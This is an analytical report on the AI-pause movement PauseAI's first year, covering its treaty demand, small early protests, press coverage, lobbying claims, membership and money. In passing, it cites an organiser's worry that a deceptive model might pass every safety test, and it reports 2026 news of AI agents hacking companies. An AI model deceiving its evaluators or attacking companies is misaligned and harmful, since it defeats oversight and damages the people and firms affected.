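# PauseAI's first year, 2023–2024: what its organisers say their protests and lobbying achieved

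## What PauseAI is, and where its organisers look back on the first year

PauseAI is an international volunteer movement that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Its supporters worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent catastrophe for humanity. They hold protests, write to and meet politicians, and try to recruit others to do the same. A year after its founding, the movement had legal entities in three countries and had just held protests in thirteen.

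The organisers published no single review of that year. They describe it across web pages, fundraising appeals, forum posts and interviews, most of which they produced for other purposes.

### From an open letter to a movement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The letter also asked for independent audits and for public tracking of large pools of computing power. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). No pause followed, and a year later the institute pointed out that companies had invested vast sums in training still larger systems.

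Meindertsma had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and thought that research on making AI safe was falling behind research on making it capable. In the spring of 2023, he put his job running a software firm on hold to organise people. PauseAI's *About Us* page dates the movement's beginning to a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on 23 May, but PauseAI's own list of protests includes an earlier one, outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May. Perhaps someone else started the London protest and PauseAI adopted it afterwards.

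Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked at a think tank, took up the same cause in the United States. She has written that she got the word "pause" from the open letter, and that polls showing wide public agreement with the idea inspired her. She describes the institute and the PauseAI groups as completely independent of each other, although the institute has since funded both PauseAI US and the Dutch organisation.

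### The demand

Unlike the open letter, which asked companies to pause for a minimum period, PauseAI asks governments for a pause that lasts until a condition is met. Its fullest statement of this demand is a proposal (PauseAI, 2024), but this version is dated 9 October 2024, five months after the first year ended, so its details may not match what the founders asked for in May 2023.

Under that proposal, governments would agree on a treaty at a summit, and every member state of the United Nations would then sign it. The treaty would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval before any training run above a certain size, and again before releasing a model. PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for training runs.

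A stricter rule covers general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4: nobody may train one unless its safety can be guaranteed. A system falls under the rule if it meets any one of these tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer;
- its developers or regulators expect its capabilities to exceed those of GPT-4.

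An inspector can check the first two from a training plan. The third requires forecasting what a model will be able to do before anyone has trained it, which is hard. The threshold for approval is also a thousand times lower than the parameter threshold for the ban, so the agency would license many models that nobody regards as dangerous. The ban does not cover narrow systems, such as software that diagnoses cancer from images.

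To enforce all this, PauseAI proposes tracking chips, inspecting data centres, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers. It argues that global oversight is feasible because so few firms make the chips. It concedes that this will not last, because training gets cheaper every year and a superintelligent system might one day need only consumer hardware. PauseAI would then consider limits on publishing new training algorithms and on improving computer chips, which are much larger interventions than the word "pause" suggests.

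PauseAI wants individual countries to act now without waiting for others, above all the United States, or even California alone. But it accepts that no country will give up its competitive advantage for long while others carry on, which is why it proposes the treaty.

For its first two years, the movement called the Pause "temporary". In September 2025 PauseAI dropped the word from its public statement, explaining that some readers took it as a prediction that the safety problem would soon be solved. Elmore says the demand was for an indefinite pause from the beginning. The 2024 proposal supports her account, since it sets no end date and adds that the paused training should never resume if the problem turns out to be unsolvable. By 2026 PauseAI's organisers were describing the Pause as a means rather than their end goal. They argued in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement.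 PauseAI is building it* that a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies and needs one clear demand.

### Volunteers first, legal bodies later

PauseAI had no legal entity for its first seven months. According to PauseAI's *Legal information*, the first was a British company, formed on 28 December 2023. PauseAI US registered in California on 24 January 2024, and the Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, followed on 13 February. The foundation, also known as PauseAI Global, coordinates the movement outside the United States. It has Dutch charity status and an unpaid board of three, chaired by Meindertsma.

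According to an unsigned planning note from the organisers, written around the turn of that year, PauseAI ran almost entirely on volunteers. The writer thought this made it feel grassroots and legitimate and avoided jealousy between paid and unpaid people, but limited what it could do. The note lists staff the movement wanted to hire but could not yet afford.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Elmore, who described herself in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election* as its executive director and only fundraiser. At first it received donations through Manifund, a funding platform that lent it charitable status, but it later obtained its own.

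The division matters when deciding whom to credit for results. PauseAI Global counts a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices on 12 February 2024 among its milestones. PauseAI US was then less than three weeks old, and the Dutch foundation did not yet exist. When organisers write that "PauseAI" did something in the first year, they usually mean a loose network of people rather than either organisation.

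The foundation's formal accounts will not settle much either, because they leave out the first nine of the twelve months from May 2023 to May 2024. Its first bookkeeping year runs from February 2024 to the end of 2025, and in PauseAI's *Legal Information* the board commits to publishing an annual report within six months of that date.

### Where the organisers describe the year

Searches found no anniversary post from May 2024. PauseAI's website index lists protests, guides and policy papers, but no review of the year. LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, has a *PauseAI* page that gathers posts about the movement, but it doesn't include a review either. Web searches for one on PauseAI's Substack newsletter and on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's discussion site, also found nothing.

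Some later texts mark anniversaries or look back, but none of them reviews PauseAI's first year in detail. Aguirre's post of March 2024 marks the anniversary of the open letter. *One Year of PauseAI UK*, published by Joseph Miller in June 2026, covers the British group's work in 2025 and 2026. Miller wrote it when the group had no confirmed funding beyond that month. The September 2025 newsletter looks back over "the last two years" in a few sentences at the start of a hiring notice.

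*About Us*, the page that introduces PauseAI to newcomers on its website, lists three milestones from the first year: the protests at the Bletchley Park summit, at OpenAI and before the Seoul summit. PauseAI compiled the full list no earlier than June 2025, and apart from a line on the network's growth it consists of protests and one training event. It omits volunteers' quiet lobbying of politicians, which PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, has credited in a forum comment with most of the movement's results.

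On its donation page in 2024, PauseAI listed its achievements so far as its recruits, media appearances, meetings with politicians and "15+ protests in 7 countries". Gordon (2024), in the *TIME* article *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development*, reported protests in thirteen countries that May, so the donation page either predates May or was out of date. In a later version, PauseAI put its media appearances at more than thirty but left the number of countries at seven. Because the outdated figure understates the movement's reach, it is some evidence of carelessness but not of exaggeration.

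PauseAI's roadmap, an undated page from late 2024, lists achievements alongside funding scenarios ranging from nothing to more than a million euros. PauseAI explains that it moves items from its plans to the achievements once they are complete, so the list consists largely of finished tasks, such as writing guides, launching a newsletter and setting up a contact database. It includes no change in any law or government position. PauseAI counted polishing the way new volunteers join as one achievement. In a later version, it removed that entry and made improving the same process part of the job of a director it hoped to hire.

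In August 2024, Meindertsma posted PauseAI's appeal *Help the largest AI activist group grow* on Manifund, seeking €42,000 for small stipends to twenty local organisers. Only one line looks back, on the size of the membership, but the appeal discusses what might go wrong more openly than the website does. Meindertsma warned that unclear expectations could waste organisers' effort, that too much central control could reduce their initiative, and that badly vetted volunteers could misrepresent the risks of AI and damage the cause. Michael Dickens, one of the donors, gave through Manifund because requests there tend to include information that organisations leave off their own sites. He thought it too early to say whether PauseAI was doing a good job.

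The organisers explained themselves at greater length in interviews, usually with friendly hosts. In *#5 Joep Meindertsma on founding PauseAI and strategies for communicating AI risk*, Sarah talked with Meindertsma, the founder, for 47 minutes about how he came to the subject, the emotional strain of taking it seriously and his view of recent policy. The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* is about two hours long and dates from the months after Elmore's first two protests. Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed Elmore, later donated a small sum to Meindertsma's appeal, though he had reservations about how few people the protests had drawn.

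Most of these texts were written to attract money, votes or volunteers, so their writers had good reason to list what went well and little reason to list what did not. The numbers they give are round minimums without a date or a method of counting. The meaning of "member" also changes. In 2024 it meant an account on the movement's chat server, of which PauseAI counted more than 2,000, but the newsletter of September 2025 claims growth to "over 600 members". The texts are reasonably good evidence that an event took place, since outsiders could check, and for unflattering admissions, such as the lack of money for full-time staff. They are weak evidence on whether a protest or a letter changed anybody's mind, and they seldom try to show it.

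### Joseph Miller's case for joining

*Why I'm doing PauseAI* is the most developed argument by an organiser from the end of the first year. Miller, who now heads PauseAI UK, posted it on 30 April 2024 while recruiting for the protests of 13 May. It contains almost nothing about what earlier protests had achieved, and his reasoning explains why he did not think that mattered.

Miller began with GPT-5, which he guessed OpenAI was about to start training. He thought it very unlikely to end the world, but more likely to kill him than a plane crash or a brain tumour. Developers could forecast how well a new model would predict text but little else about it, and a sufficiently deceptive model might pass every safety test. He was more worried about GPT-6. Few people working on AI policy were trying to stop its creation, and few safety researchers expected to have robust methods ready in time, so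 he concluded that the world needed a backup plan.

Protest suited the purpose, he argued, because it needs no new ideas, unlike technical research, and no permission, unlike work inside government. He also considered AI an easier target than fossil fuels. Climate campaigners ask people to rebuild the energy system, while opponents of AI want to ban something that does not exist yet and that hardly anyone outside the industry badly wants. Miller granted that the public might be giving up large benefits, but doubted that many people would be upset about it. He took the American sugar lobby as his model, quoting a politician who made one joke about the industry and then took calls from worried constituents for five weeks.

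Finally, Miller argued that people react late to exponential change, and expected a sudden wave of alarm once AI began to threaten jobs. A small movement built beforehand could then grow quickly, so judging the protests by their current size would be like judging AI by its current models. This position is coherent, but it puts the test of success in the future, so nothing that happened between May 2023 and May 2024 could count for or against it.

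One of Miller's supporting claims was that OpenAI had told the British government it would not hand over GPT-5 for testing before release. On 17 May he added a note that this was probably false. He also claimed that OpenAI was rapidly losing safety researchers. A reader objected that his links showed only two departures, but within weeks Jan Leike had left and the company had disbanded its Superalignment safety team.

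Readers also asked Miller how much risk he would tolerate. He answered that about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from each new GPT model would be acceptable given the benefits, and that he would have been content to see GPT-5 released and a pause begin after it. One reader multiplied that chance by eight billion people, got 800,000 expected deaths and called the figure wild. Another would accept a pause only if the chance of doom from AI exceeded one in three. The two thresholds are not directly comparable, because Miller's applies to a single model and the reader's to AI as a whole, but the difference between them largely explains how people who all take extinction seriously can disagree about a pause.

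Another critic doubted that a mass movement would keep to its goals. He pointed out that environmentalists had harmed their own goals by spending enormous effort fighting nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that people who support a political movement cannot easily withdraw that support. Miller called this probably the best argument against PauseAI. He replied that the world's existing path was riskier still, and that a movement with its policy in its name would be harder to divert than one with a vague aim such as environmental justice.

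## The protests and how the press reported them

Miller had written more cautiously about protest six months earlier. On 12 October 2023, nine days before PauseAI's first international day of protest, he, Elmore and Meindertsma (username joepio) published a long list of open questions in *The International PauseAI Protest* (Miller, Elmore and joepio, 2023). They were also advertising the event and admitted that this might have biased them.

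### What the organisers expected

The post treats whether a pause would be good and whether campaigning for one would be good as separate questions. On the first, it is confident only that the risk from AI was unacceptable on the existing path. Whether a pause would lower the risk was less clear. One worry was "hardware overhang". If computer chips kept improving during a pause, developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and capabilities might jump. That danger might be worth accepting if safety researchers mainly needed time. But if they needed more advanced models to study, a pause could waste the period that mattered most.

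Campaigning for a pause could also do good or harm regardless of whether a pause is a good idea. It might push companies to try harder on safety, or make them hostile to anyone who raised existential risk. Miller and colleagues asked whether protests would make AI safety a partisan issue, use up goodwill that others needed for quiet influence inside laboratories and governments, or lead employers to reject people who had protested. As a possible benefit, they suggested that protests might widen the range of policies politicians felt able to discuss. They also asked whether sympathetic press attention could justify the time spent protesting, and how valuable it would be to found a protest movement if one was going to arise anyway.

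The post contains no forecast of attendance or coverage, so nobody can check it against what happened. Most of the harms it lists could also occur only if the public noticed the protests, and those of the first year were probably too small to polarise anyone. The record provides more evidence about press attention and the value of starting early.

### From Google DeepMind to the Seoul summit

PauseAI's list of protests has fifteen entries from May 2023 to February 2024, two of which are marked as not officially PauseAI's. The list gives dates and places but no attendance figures, so the numbers below come from reporters and participants' memories.

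| Date | Place | Target | People present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May 2023 | London | Google DeepMind | 2 |
| 20 May 2023 | San Francisco | OpenAI | unknown |
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels | Microsoft | 5 |
| 24 May 2023 (unofficial) | London | Talk by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman | 2 or 3 |
| 8 June–18 July 2023 | London | Four protests, the first in Parliament Square | unknown |
| 21 October 2023 | Seven cities | Governments, before the Bletchley Park summit | unknown |
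| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | The first AI safety summit | unknown |
| 12 February 2024 | San Francisco | OpenAI | dozens |
| 13 May 2024 | Thirteen countries | In London, the science ministry | about 20 in London |

The other four took place at the United Nations building in New York, in Melbourne, in the Netherlands and, unofficially, in San Francisco.

The figure for Google DeepMind comes from Miller, who told a local newspaper about it three years later. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that a campaigner named Alistair Stewart organised the protest and that only Miller turned up. PauseAI may have preferred to date its beginning to Brussels because the turnout was so small. Miller may also have been remembering only one of the four days.

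Volpicelli (2023) attended the Brussels protest for Politico and, in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, counted five protesters and called the demonstration "puny". One worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation concerned with threats to humanity, and another was a robotics student. PauseAI's chat server then had about 140 members, and Meindertsma said most of them worked in technology or had a background in AI safety. He had arranged to meet a European Commission official that day, but the meeting did not go ahead as planned.

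PauseAI protested against Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic to build more powerful systems (PauseAI, 2023). But the protesters directed their demands at governments. They wanted the European Union in particular to organise a summit on AI risks, and they called for a pause until the world was sufficiently prepared. Britain held a summit that November, and the organisers have since claimed some influence on it.

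The organisers of the 21 October protest wanted to put pressure on that summit. They asked politicians to regulate AI systems before training begins, because a dangerous capability is hard to contain once it exists. They also asked companies that privately feared the technology to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle.

The number of countries involved is uncertain. Miller and colleagues promised protests in seven countries and called the event the biggest AI protest ever, but an announcement the day before listed seven locations in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. Somebody may have confused locations with countries, or a city may have dropped out. Both figures describe plans and don't measure turnout. A separate group, Align the World, organised the Ottawa protest, so PauseAI can't take sole credit for the day.

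PauseAI's donation page claims "15+ protests in 7 countries". The October protests took place in six countries, and Belgium makes seven. The list has exactly fifteen entries if the October protests count as one and the two unofficial protests are included. The page therefore probably dates from before May 2024. Its total is slightly too high because PauseAI did not officially hold two of the protests, but also too low because it counts protests in seven cities as one.

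A larger crowd gathered in San Francisco in February 2024, with dozens of people from two groups, according to The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*. They were responding partly to a change in OpenAI's rules on military use, which the organisers had misdescribed. Both groups wanted OpenAI to end its work with the military and wanted outside regulation of AI development. Their main concern was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

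The last protests of the year took place on 13 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. Gordon reported protests in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and Norway. The other reported figure is fourteen cities. Both can be correct if almost every country had a single protest, which would mean that the movement was spread thinly across many countries. In London, where Gordon was present, about twenty people stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

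The London protests had grown from two people to about twenty in a year, and the number of countries taking part on a single day had roughly doubled since October.

### What the coverage contained

Politico and Euronews published articles about the Brussels protest, though only five people took part. PauseAI's media list from early 2024 has thirteen entries. PauseAI labels those two articles as coverage of Brussels, and three others, from Bloomberg, VentureBeat and ReadWrite, as coverage of the February protest at OpenAI. It labels none as coverage of the protests on 21 October or at Bletchley Park, although three entries have no description and might concern either.

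Judging by the labels, editors seem to have cared less about turnout than about a protest's target and timing. The Brussels protest took place the week the head of Google was in the city and Altman was touring European capitals, so reporters were already writing about AI companies and needed someone to represent the opposition. At Bletchley Park, the protesters had to compete with the summit itself for attention.

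The tone of the coverage varied. Volpicelli made fun of the group's size but explained its fears seriously, and pointed out that Elon Musk and members of the European Parliament had called for similar things. Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* quotes Wired's report on the London protest of May 2024, which begins with about twenty people, mostly young men, practising a chant. They call for safe AI, ask themselves when they want it, and hesitate until someone suggests "Later?" After a huddle, they decide to demand an immediate pause instead.

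Gordon covered the same protest more sympathetically for *TIME*. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, told her that demand for freelance work had fallen sharply since ChatGPT appeared. Steele said she was protesting mainly because she feared worse from future systems. Gordon also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought people were exploiting fear of a technology that would bring great benefits.

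Reporters gave different accounts of what the protesters wanted. Volpicelli wrote that they wanted a stop to the release of ever more powerful systems and a treaty for all governments to sign. Gordon wrote that they wanted governments to freeze new models and let companies continue only if they accepted thorough safety evaluations, which is a much easier condition to meet than proving a model safe. Wired described PauseAI as petitioning the companies, much as the open letter of March 2023 had done. Someone who read only one of these articles might have misunderstood PauseAI's central demand.

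PauseAI's fundraising texts summarise this coverage as a number of media appearances, first more than 30 and later more than 40. If PauseAI counted them the same way it compiled its list, an "appearance" is any published item that features the movement or its arguments, whoever produced it. The list includes an article in *TIME* that PauseAI wrote itself, two podcast interviews with Meindertsma and a magazine piece on the danger of relying on safety tests. Three reports of one protest are listed as three entries, and a podcast counts as much as a Bloomberg report.

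The tally shows that editors and podcast hosts were willing to give PauseAI space, which is an achievement for unpaid volunteers. It doesn't measure how many people saw each item or whether it made them more or less sympathetic, and it counts an article that called the movement puny the same as one that won it recruits.

### The argument over small protests

Critics in the AI safety community objected that PauseAI had never drawn a hundred people to one place. An organiser of the San Francisco protests conceded that turnout there had stayed at 25 to 40, but said the movement had added locations and become better organised. The organiser also argued that holding small protests is the only way to get to big ones.

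One critic disagreed, based on experience in the campaigns against SOPA, an American bill on online piracy, and the rebuilding of Stuttgart's railway station. Those protests had been large almost from the start. The critic thought big protests follow intense discussion in the press and on social media, and that a movement that has not grown for many months will probably not start growing. If so, beginning early would achieve little and might make the public slightly harder to interest later.

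The organiser answered that sudden protests usually rest on older organising, and gave the Women's March as an example. Someone else in the discussion made the same point about Stuttgart, where environmental campaigners had been active for years. This person also argued, much as Miller had in April 2024, that a small group like PauseAI might prove its worth only after an alarming event. Their example was Germany, which had mass protests after the nuclear accident at Fukushima because it already had a strong environmental movement, while almost nothing happened in other countries.

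This second defence is easier to believe, but it is a weaker argument for protesting. It requires only that an organisation survive until people need it, not that small protests grow into large ones, and a group could survive through meetings and mailing lists without holding any protests. When another critic asked for evidence that small protests help, the organiser replied that no good dataset exists because movements differ in too many ways.

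When AI protests had barely begun, one forum writer predicted that a movement made up only of effective altruists would hold tiny protests that might earn a few curious articles but would influence nobody. The writer argued that to grow, the movement would have to join forces with people who cared about the harms AI was already causing.

### Attendance after the first year

For a while, low turnout supported the critics' case. Miller says that by mid-2025, two years after the first protest, PauseAI's largest protest in Britain had drawn fewer than 50 people. He then began to spend most of his time on the British group.

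On 28 February 2026 several groups marched together through London, from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. They demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, an independent report, gives a peak of about 300 people. It also cites an estimate of 500 over the whole day from Pull the Plug, another organiser, which includes people who came to a discussion afterwards.

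Pull the Plug is a British campaign, founded in late 2025, that focuses on AI's present harms. Miller estimated that the two groups turned out in equal numbers, which would make PauseAI's share about 150, though he thought that figure a little low because many people had come for both. The crowd included illustrators who accused AI companies of stealing their work, and many marchers complained about data centres and their use of water. This was a much broader group than the technologists of 2023, which fits the forum writer's prediction about coalitions.

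Miller expected the march to be the first coalition protest by different AI activist groups. PauseAI and No AGI had already protested together at OpenAI two years earlier, so the new element was the alliance between people who feared extinction and people who had other complaints.

In the press release for the march, Miller said that every PauseAI protest was bigger than the last. He later acknowledged an exception in February 2025, when he was busy and put far less work into organising. He added that attendance always depends heavily on that work. Turnout therefore reflects the organisers' effort as well as public concern, so a small crowd in 2023 does not show that few people cared.

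The next jump came in September 2026, when tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days, following news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by 2030, Foot reported. Miller said that growth had been fairly steady for three years and that everything had then changed in a week. On 21 November about 1,000 people marched to Downing Street to demand a pause, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, credits PauseAI with the march. Miller had earlier estimated that attendance was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, February's 300 people would have become about 700 by November.

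The protests grew, at least in London, where the critic who expected a movement with flat numbers to stay small was wrong. But the early protests may not have caused this growth, since the two largest increases followed an alliance with other campaigns and a wave of frightening news. The Fukushima comparison fits these events better than the claim that small protests grow into big ones by themselves. The clearest link to the first year is Miller, who joined a one-person protest in 2023 and was running the British group when the crowds arrived.

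## Lobbying, membership and money in the organisers' own figures

Meindertsma thinks people pay too much attention to the protests. In a forum comment, he called them a small part of what PauseAI does and said most of its results had come through "invisible volunteer lobbying". He was replying to someone who thought PauseAI mainly did media work and protests, and who wanted a new organisation to put worried citizens in direct contact with politicians. Meindertsma said he had spent far more of his own time emailing, meeting and informing politicians and journalists.

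In Meindertsma's account, protests and lobbying support each other. Protests attract attention, and some of the people who notice them join, then write to their representatives and ask to meet them. A politician who recognises PauseAI's name from the protests can see that the volunteer represents a larger group. Meindertsma pointed out that Greenpeace had combined protest and lobbying in this way for decades.

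### Letters, guides and meetings

Most early volunteers had no advocacy experience, according to Maxime Fournes, now PauseAI's chief executive, and Matilda da Rui in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Meindertsma ran several workshops on writing to politicians and built a web app, *Email Builder*, that helps supporters draft their emails. PauseAI prefers email because people who discuss AI risk on a chat server mostly reach others who already agree, whereas politicians, journalists and professional lobbyists all use email. It also wants the danger to become common knowledge, so that everyone knows that everyone else knows about it. A politician who is privately worried may find it easier to speak once colleagues have received the same messages.

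PauseAI's *Tips for effective lobbying*, a guide from the first year, gave volunteers the single goal of getting their country to work towards a summit at the end of 2023 that would pause AI training runs. It told them to look for skilled lobbyists who knew the local political culture, ask each contact whom to approach next, and follow up any name that several people mentioned. In a later guide, PauseAI tells volunteers to find a political "champion" in their country and to consider that person's ambitions, background and trusted peers. For American supporters, PauseAI explains how to book meetings with the offices of their representative and two senators. It reasons that members of Congress want to be re-elected and so need to know what their constituents think, and that few constituents ever get in touch.

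The guides show that PauseAI took lobbying seriously, but not how many people followed them. Outside reports from the first year record lobbying attempts. Volpicelli mentioned the postponed meeting with a European Commission official in May 2023, and three weeks later Khatsenkova (2023) reported for Euronews, in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, that the group was trying to lobby the European Union.

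The main evidence that PauseAI's lobbying meetings took place is its own word. An early version of its donation page listed "meetings with politicians and other stakeholders" among the group's achievements. By 23 November 2024, PauseAI had changed this to "many meetings". Neither version names a politician or gives a date. The later one also mentions responses to government consultations but doesn't identify the consultations, which makes the responses hard for an outsider to look up.

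The organisers may have been vague partly out of tact, since a politician who speaks frankly to a volunteer may not want the conversation published online. But they also had few records. Fournes and da Rui write that PauseAI had no way to track participation in its email campaigns until it introduced a tool called Activoice, after December 2025. PauseAI had listed a contact database among its finished tasks in 2024, but in 2026 it was still setting up a system to log contacts and responses. Meindertsma knew how he had spent his own time and what replies he had received, but he probably did not know how many letters other volunteers had sent. Nobody seems to have recorded what the letters achieved.

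Records from later years are better. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, counted 16 congressional offices he had spoken to since August 2024. PauseAI's German group has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, according to Fournes and da Rui. These figures also measure effort more than effect, but they are specific enough to challenge.

Fournes and da Rui also describe a conversation at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, in which Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. This fits Meindertsma's view that lobbying needs a visible movement behind it. It also suggests that the volunteers of 2023, who had hardly any such movement, could have persuaded a politician and still changed nothing.

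### The interview of April 2024

Clearer Thinking published *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it*, a podcast interview with Meindertsma, on 25 April 2024, but probably recorded it around December 2023, when PauseAI was about seven months old. Meindertsma says in the interview that the open letter of March 2023 came out about nine months earlier.

Meindertsma thought the largest protest had drawn perhaps 20 people, and said that journalists had covered the first protests well but had barely covered later ones. He worried that pausing AI would become a boring story. PauseAI was therefore concentrating on recruitment, and about 800 people had joined its server on Discord, a messaging app.

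This complicates his account of how protests contribute to lobbying. The server had about 140 members in May 2023, so it had grown almost sixfold, partly during a period when the protests were getting little coverage. Some recruits may have come through the early articles or heard about protests on social media. Others may have been alarmed by the news about AI and searched for a group to join.

Meindertsma named no policy that PauseAI had changed. When Spencer Greenberg, the host, asked about President Biden's executive order on AI, Meindertsma welcomed its requirement that companies test models before release. He thought such tests insufficient, because a dangerous model could be stolen or cause harm inside the laboratory before its release. He also said that politicians, whom he had spent months lobbying, were not even taking the stronger measures he wanted seriously.

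Greenberg said that voters who tell pollsters they want to slow AI down may care much more about health care or schools, an objection volunteers might also hear from politicians. Meindertsma had just cited polls showing about 70% support for slowing down, but he agreed that Greenberg was probably right. Letters from constituents could help show that they care about the issue, because writing one takes more effort than answering a survey.

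A pause until AI is "provably safe" also has no clear end. Meindertsma admitted that he could not define the condition exactly and was not convinced that anyone could build such a system. He wanted experts to write a standard, and argued that a pause can be reversed, unlike the creation of superhuman AI. This is a reasonable argument for stopping, but it would give legislators little to put in a bill.

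### The claim about the Bletchley Park summit

PauseAI's most specific suggestion of influence in its first year concerns the British summit. In *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*, written before the Seoul meeting, the organisers say their primary goal was to convince one government to hold a summit on AI, and that the British government announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". They do not say the protest caused the announcement, but a reader could easily conclude that it did.

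PauseAI had already used the Brussels protest to ask for a summit, so the organisers did not invent that goal after the event.

The organisers' five-week interval is wrong. The UK government announced the summit on 7 June 2023, in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. That was 19 days after the protest outside Google DeepMind began on 19 May, and 15 days after the one in Brussels. PauseAI had not yet held a protest on 3 May, five weeks before the announcement. Perhaps the organisers counted from the start of the group, which Volpicelli placed about a month before the Brussels protest.

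The mistake does not clearly help PauseAI's case. A shorter gap makes the coincidence more striking, but it also leaves less time for the prime minister's office to hear about a protest and for officials to plan an international summit in response.

Even a correct interval would be weak evidence of cause, because so much else happened in the same weeks. The press release mentions a warning issued a week earlier by dozens of experts that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics and nuclear weapons do, discussions among the G7 countries in Hiroshima, and the prime minister's meeting in May with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Members of the European Parliament had called for an international conference on AI in April, before PauseAI's first protest. ChatGPT and the open letter had worried both politicians and protesters, so the two groups could have acted when they did without influencing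 each other.

The press release does not mention PauseAI, but this is only weak evidence against the claim, since governments seldom credit protesters. Stronger evidence is that Meindertsma took no credit for the summit when he discussed it in the Clearer Thinking interview. Fournes and da Rui also took no credit for it in 2026, when they used Britain's role at Bletchley Park as an example of a government convening other countries.

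Showing that PauseAI had some influence would require evidence from inside the government. An email or meeting note from before 7 June might show officials discussing the group's request, or a former adviser might say that the protests had mattered. Records of when planning began would also help. If officials were already preparing the summit before 19 May, the protests cannot have prompted it, although they might still have affected its agenda. Without such evidence, PauseAI can reasonably say only that it was a very small voice among many asking for something similar.

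The summit also fell short of what PauseAI had told its volunteers to seek. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries acknowledged risks from AI, including problems of control, but the summit produced no treaty or pause on training runs. PauseAI called the declaration an important first step but far from enough.

### Members and volunteers

PauseAI has published figures for its size at irregular intervals, and none of them is clearly from May 2024.

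| Date | Source | People | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2023 | Volpicelli | About 140 Discord members | – |
| Around December 2023 | Clearer Thinking | About 800 on Discord | Largest protest about 20 people |
| 2024, after February | PauseAI, donation page | 1,000+ who had joined | 15+ protests in 7 countries |
| 23 November 2024 | PauseAI, donation page | 1,000+ who had joined | 15+ protests in 7 countries; 100+ projects |
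| 23 November 2024 | PauseAI, roadmap | 2,000+ Discord members | 100+ volunteers |
| September 2025 | PauseAI, newsletter | Over 600 members | Chapters in 13 countries |

At the end of the first year, PauseAI's Discord server probably had between 800 and a little over 2,000 members. The higher figure and the count of volunteers both date from six months later.

One of the two figures for November 2024 is twice the other, although both were on the same website on the same day. PauseAI may have neglected to update its donation page, or "people who have joined PauseAI" may mean something narrower than Discord members. The first explanation seems more likely, because the donation page still gave the same 1,000 people and seven countries in 2026.

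A Discord member is anyone who has accepted an invitation to the server and not left it. Joining is free and doesn't commit anyone to supporting a pause, attending a protest or writing a letter. The total can include people who visited once, as well as curious opponents and journalists. PauseAI probably counted its 600 members in 2025 more strictly, since the movement was growing in other respects.

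PauseAI reported at least 100 volunteers and at least 2,000 members, so roughly one member in twenty was a volunteer. If it rounded these figures down to the nearest hundred and thousand respectively, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 10%. It also counted more than 100 projects on the server, about one per volunteer, and acknowledged in its roadmap that the projects needed more structure and guidance.

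For lobbying, the number of volunteers matters more than the number of members. A hundred people spread evenly across seven countries would have meant about fourteen in each. That is enough to send some well-informed letters and arrange a few meetings, but far too few for a typical member of parliament to notice pressure from constituents, which the guides and the later strategy rely on. A more useful membership figure appeared in 2026, when PauseAI's French group had more than a hundred paying members.

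### Income and reserves

PauseAI has not published its income for the year from May 2023 to May 2024. In the planning note from around the end of 2023, it expected that hiring four or more full-time employees would require serious work on grant applications.

According to PauseAI's roadmap, the organisation had about €90,000 in the bank by 23 November 2024 and had funded small projects with more than €40,000 in microgrants. If it had already paid those grants, it must have raised at least €130,000 by then, though the roadmap does not show how much of that arrived before May. The live page still listed €90,000 as the current balance in 2026, so it does not show how much money PauseAI has now.

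The roadmap also lists a Google Ads grant of $10,000 a month from Google, whose AI laboratory was the target of the movement's first protest. The grant can be spent only on advertising. Over a full year, it would be worth more than PauseAI's bank balance at the time.

Fournes and da Rui put PauseAI's total budget since 2023 at under $600,000, or less than $200,000 a year on average. Much of the money probably came after the first year, since PauseAI described the Future of Life Institute's funding in September 2025 as a significant boost. Fournes and da Rui present the low total as evidence of efficiency, but it leaves out the value of unpaid work, including two years that Fournes spent volunteering full-time. Without a measure of results, nobody can say how much each dollar achieved.

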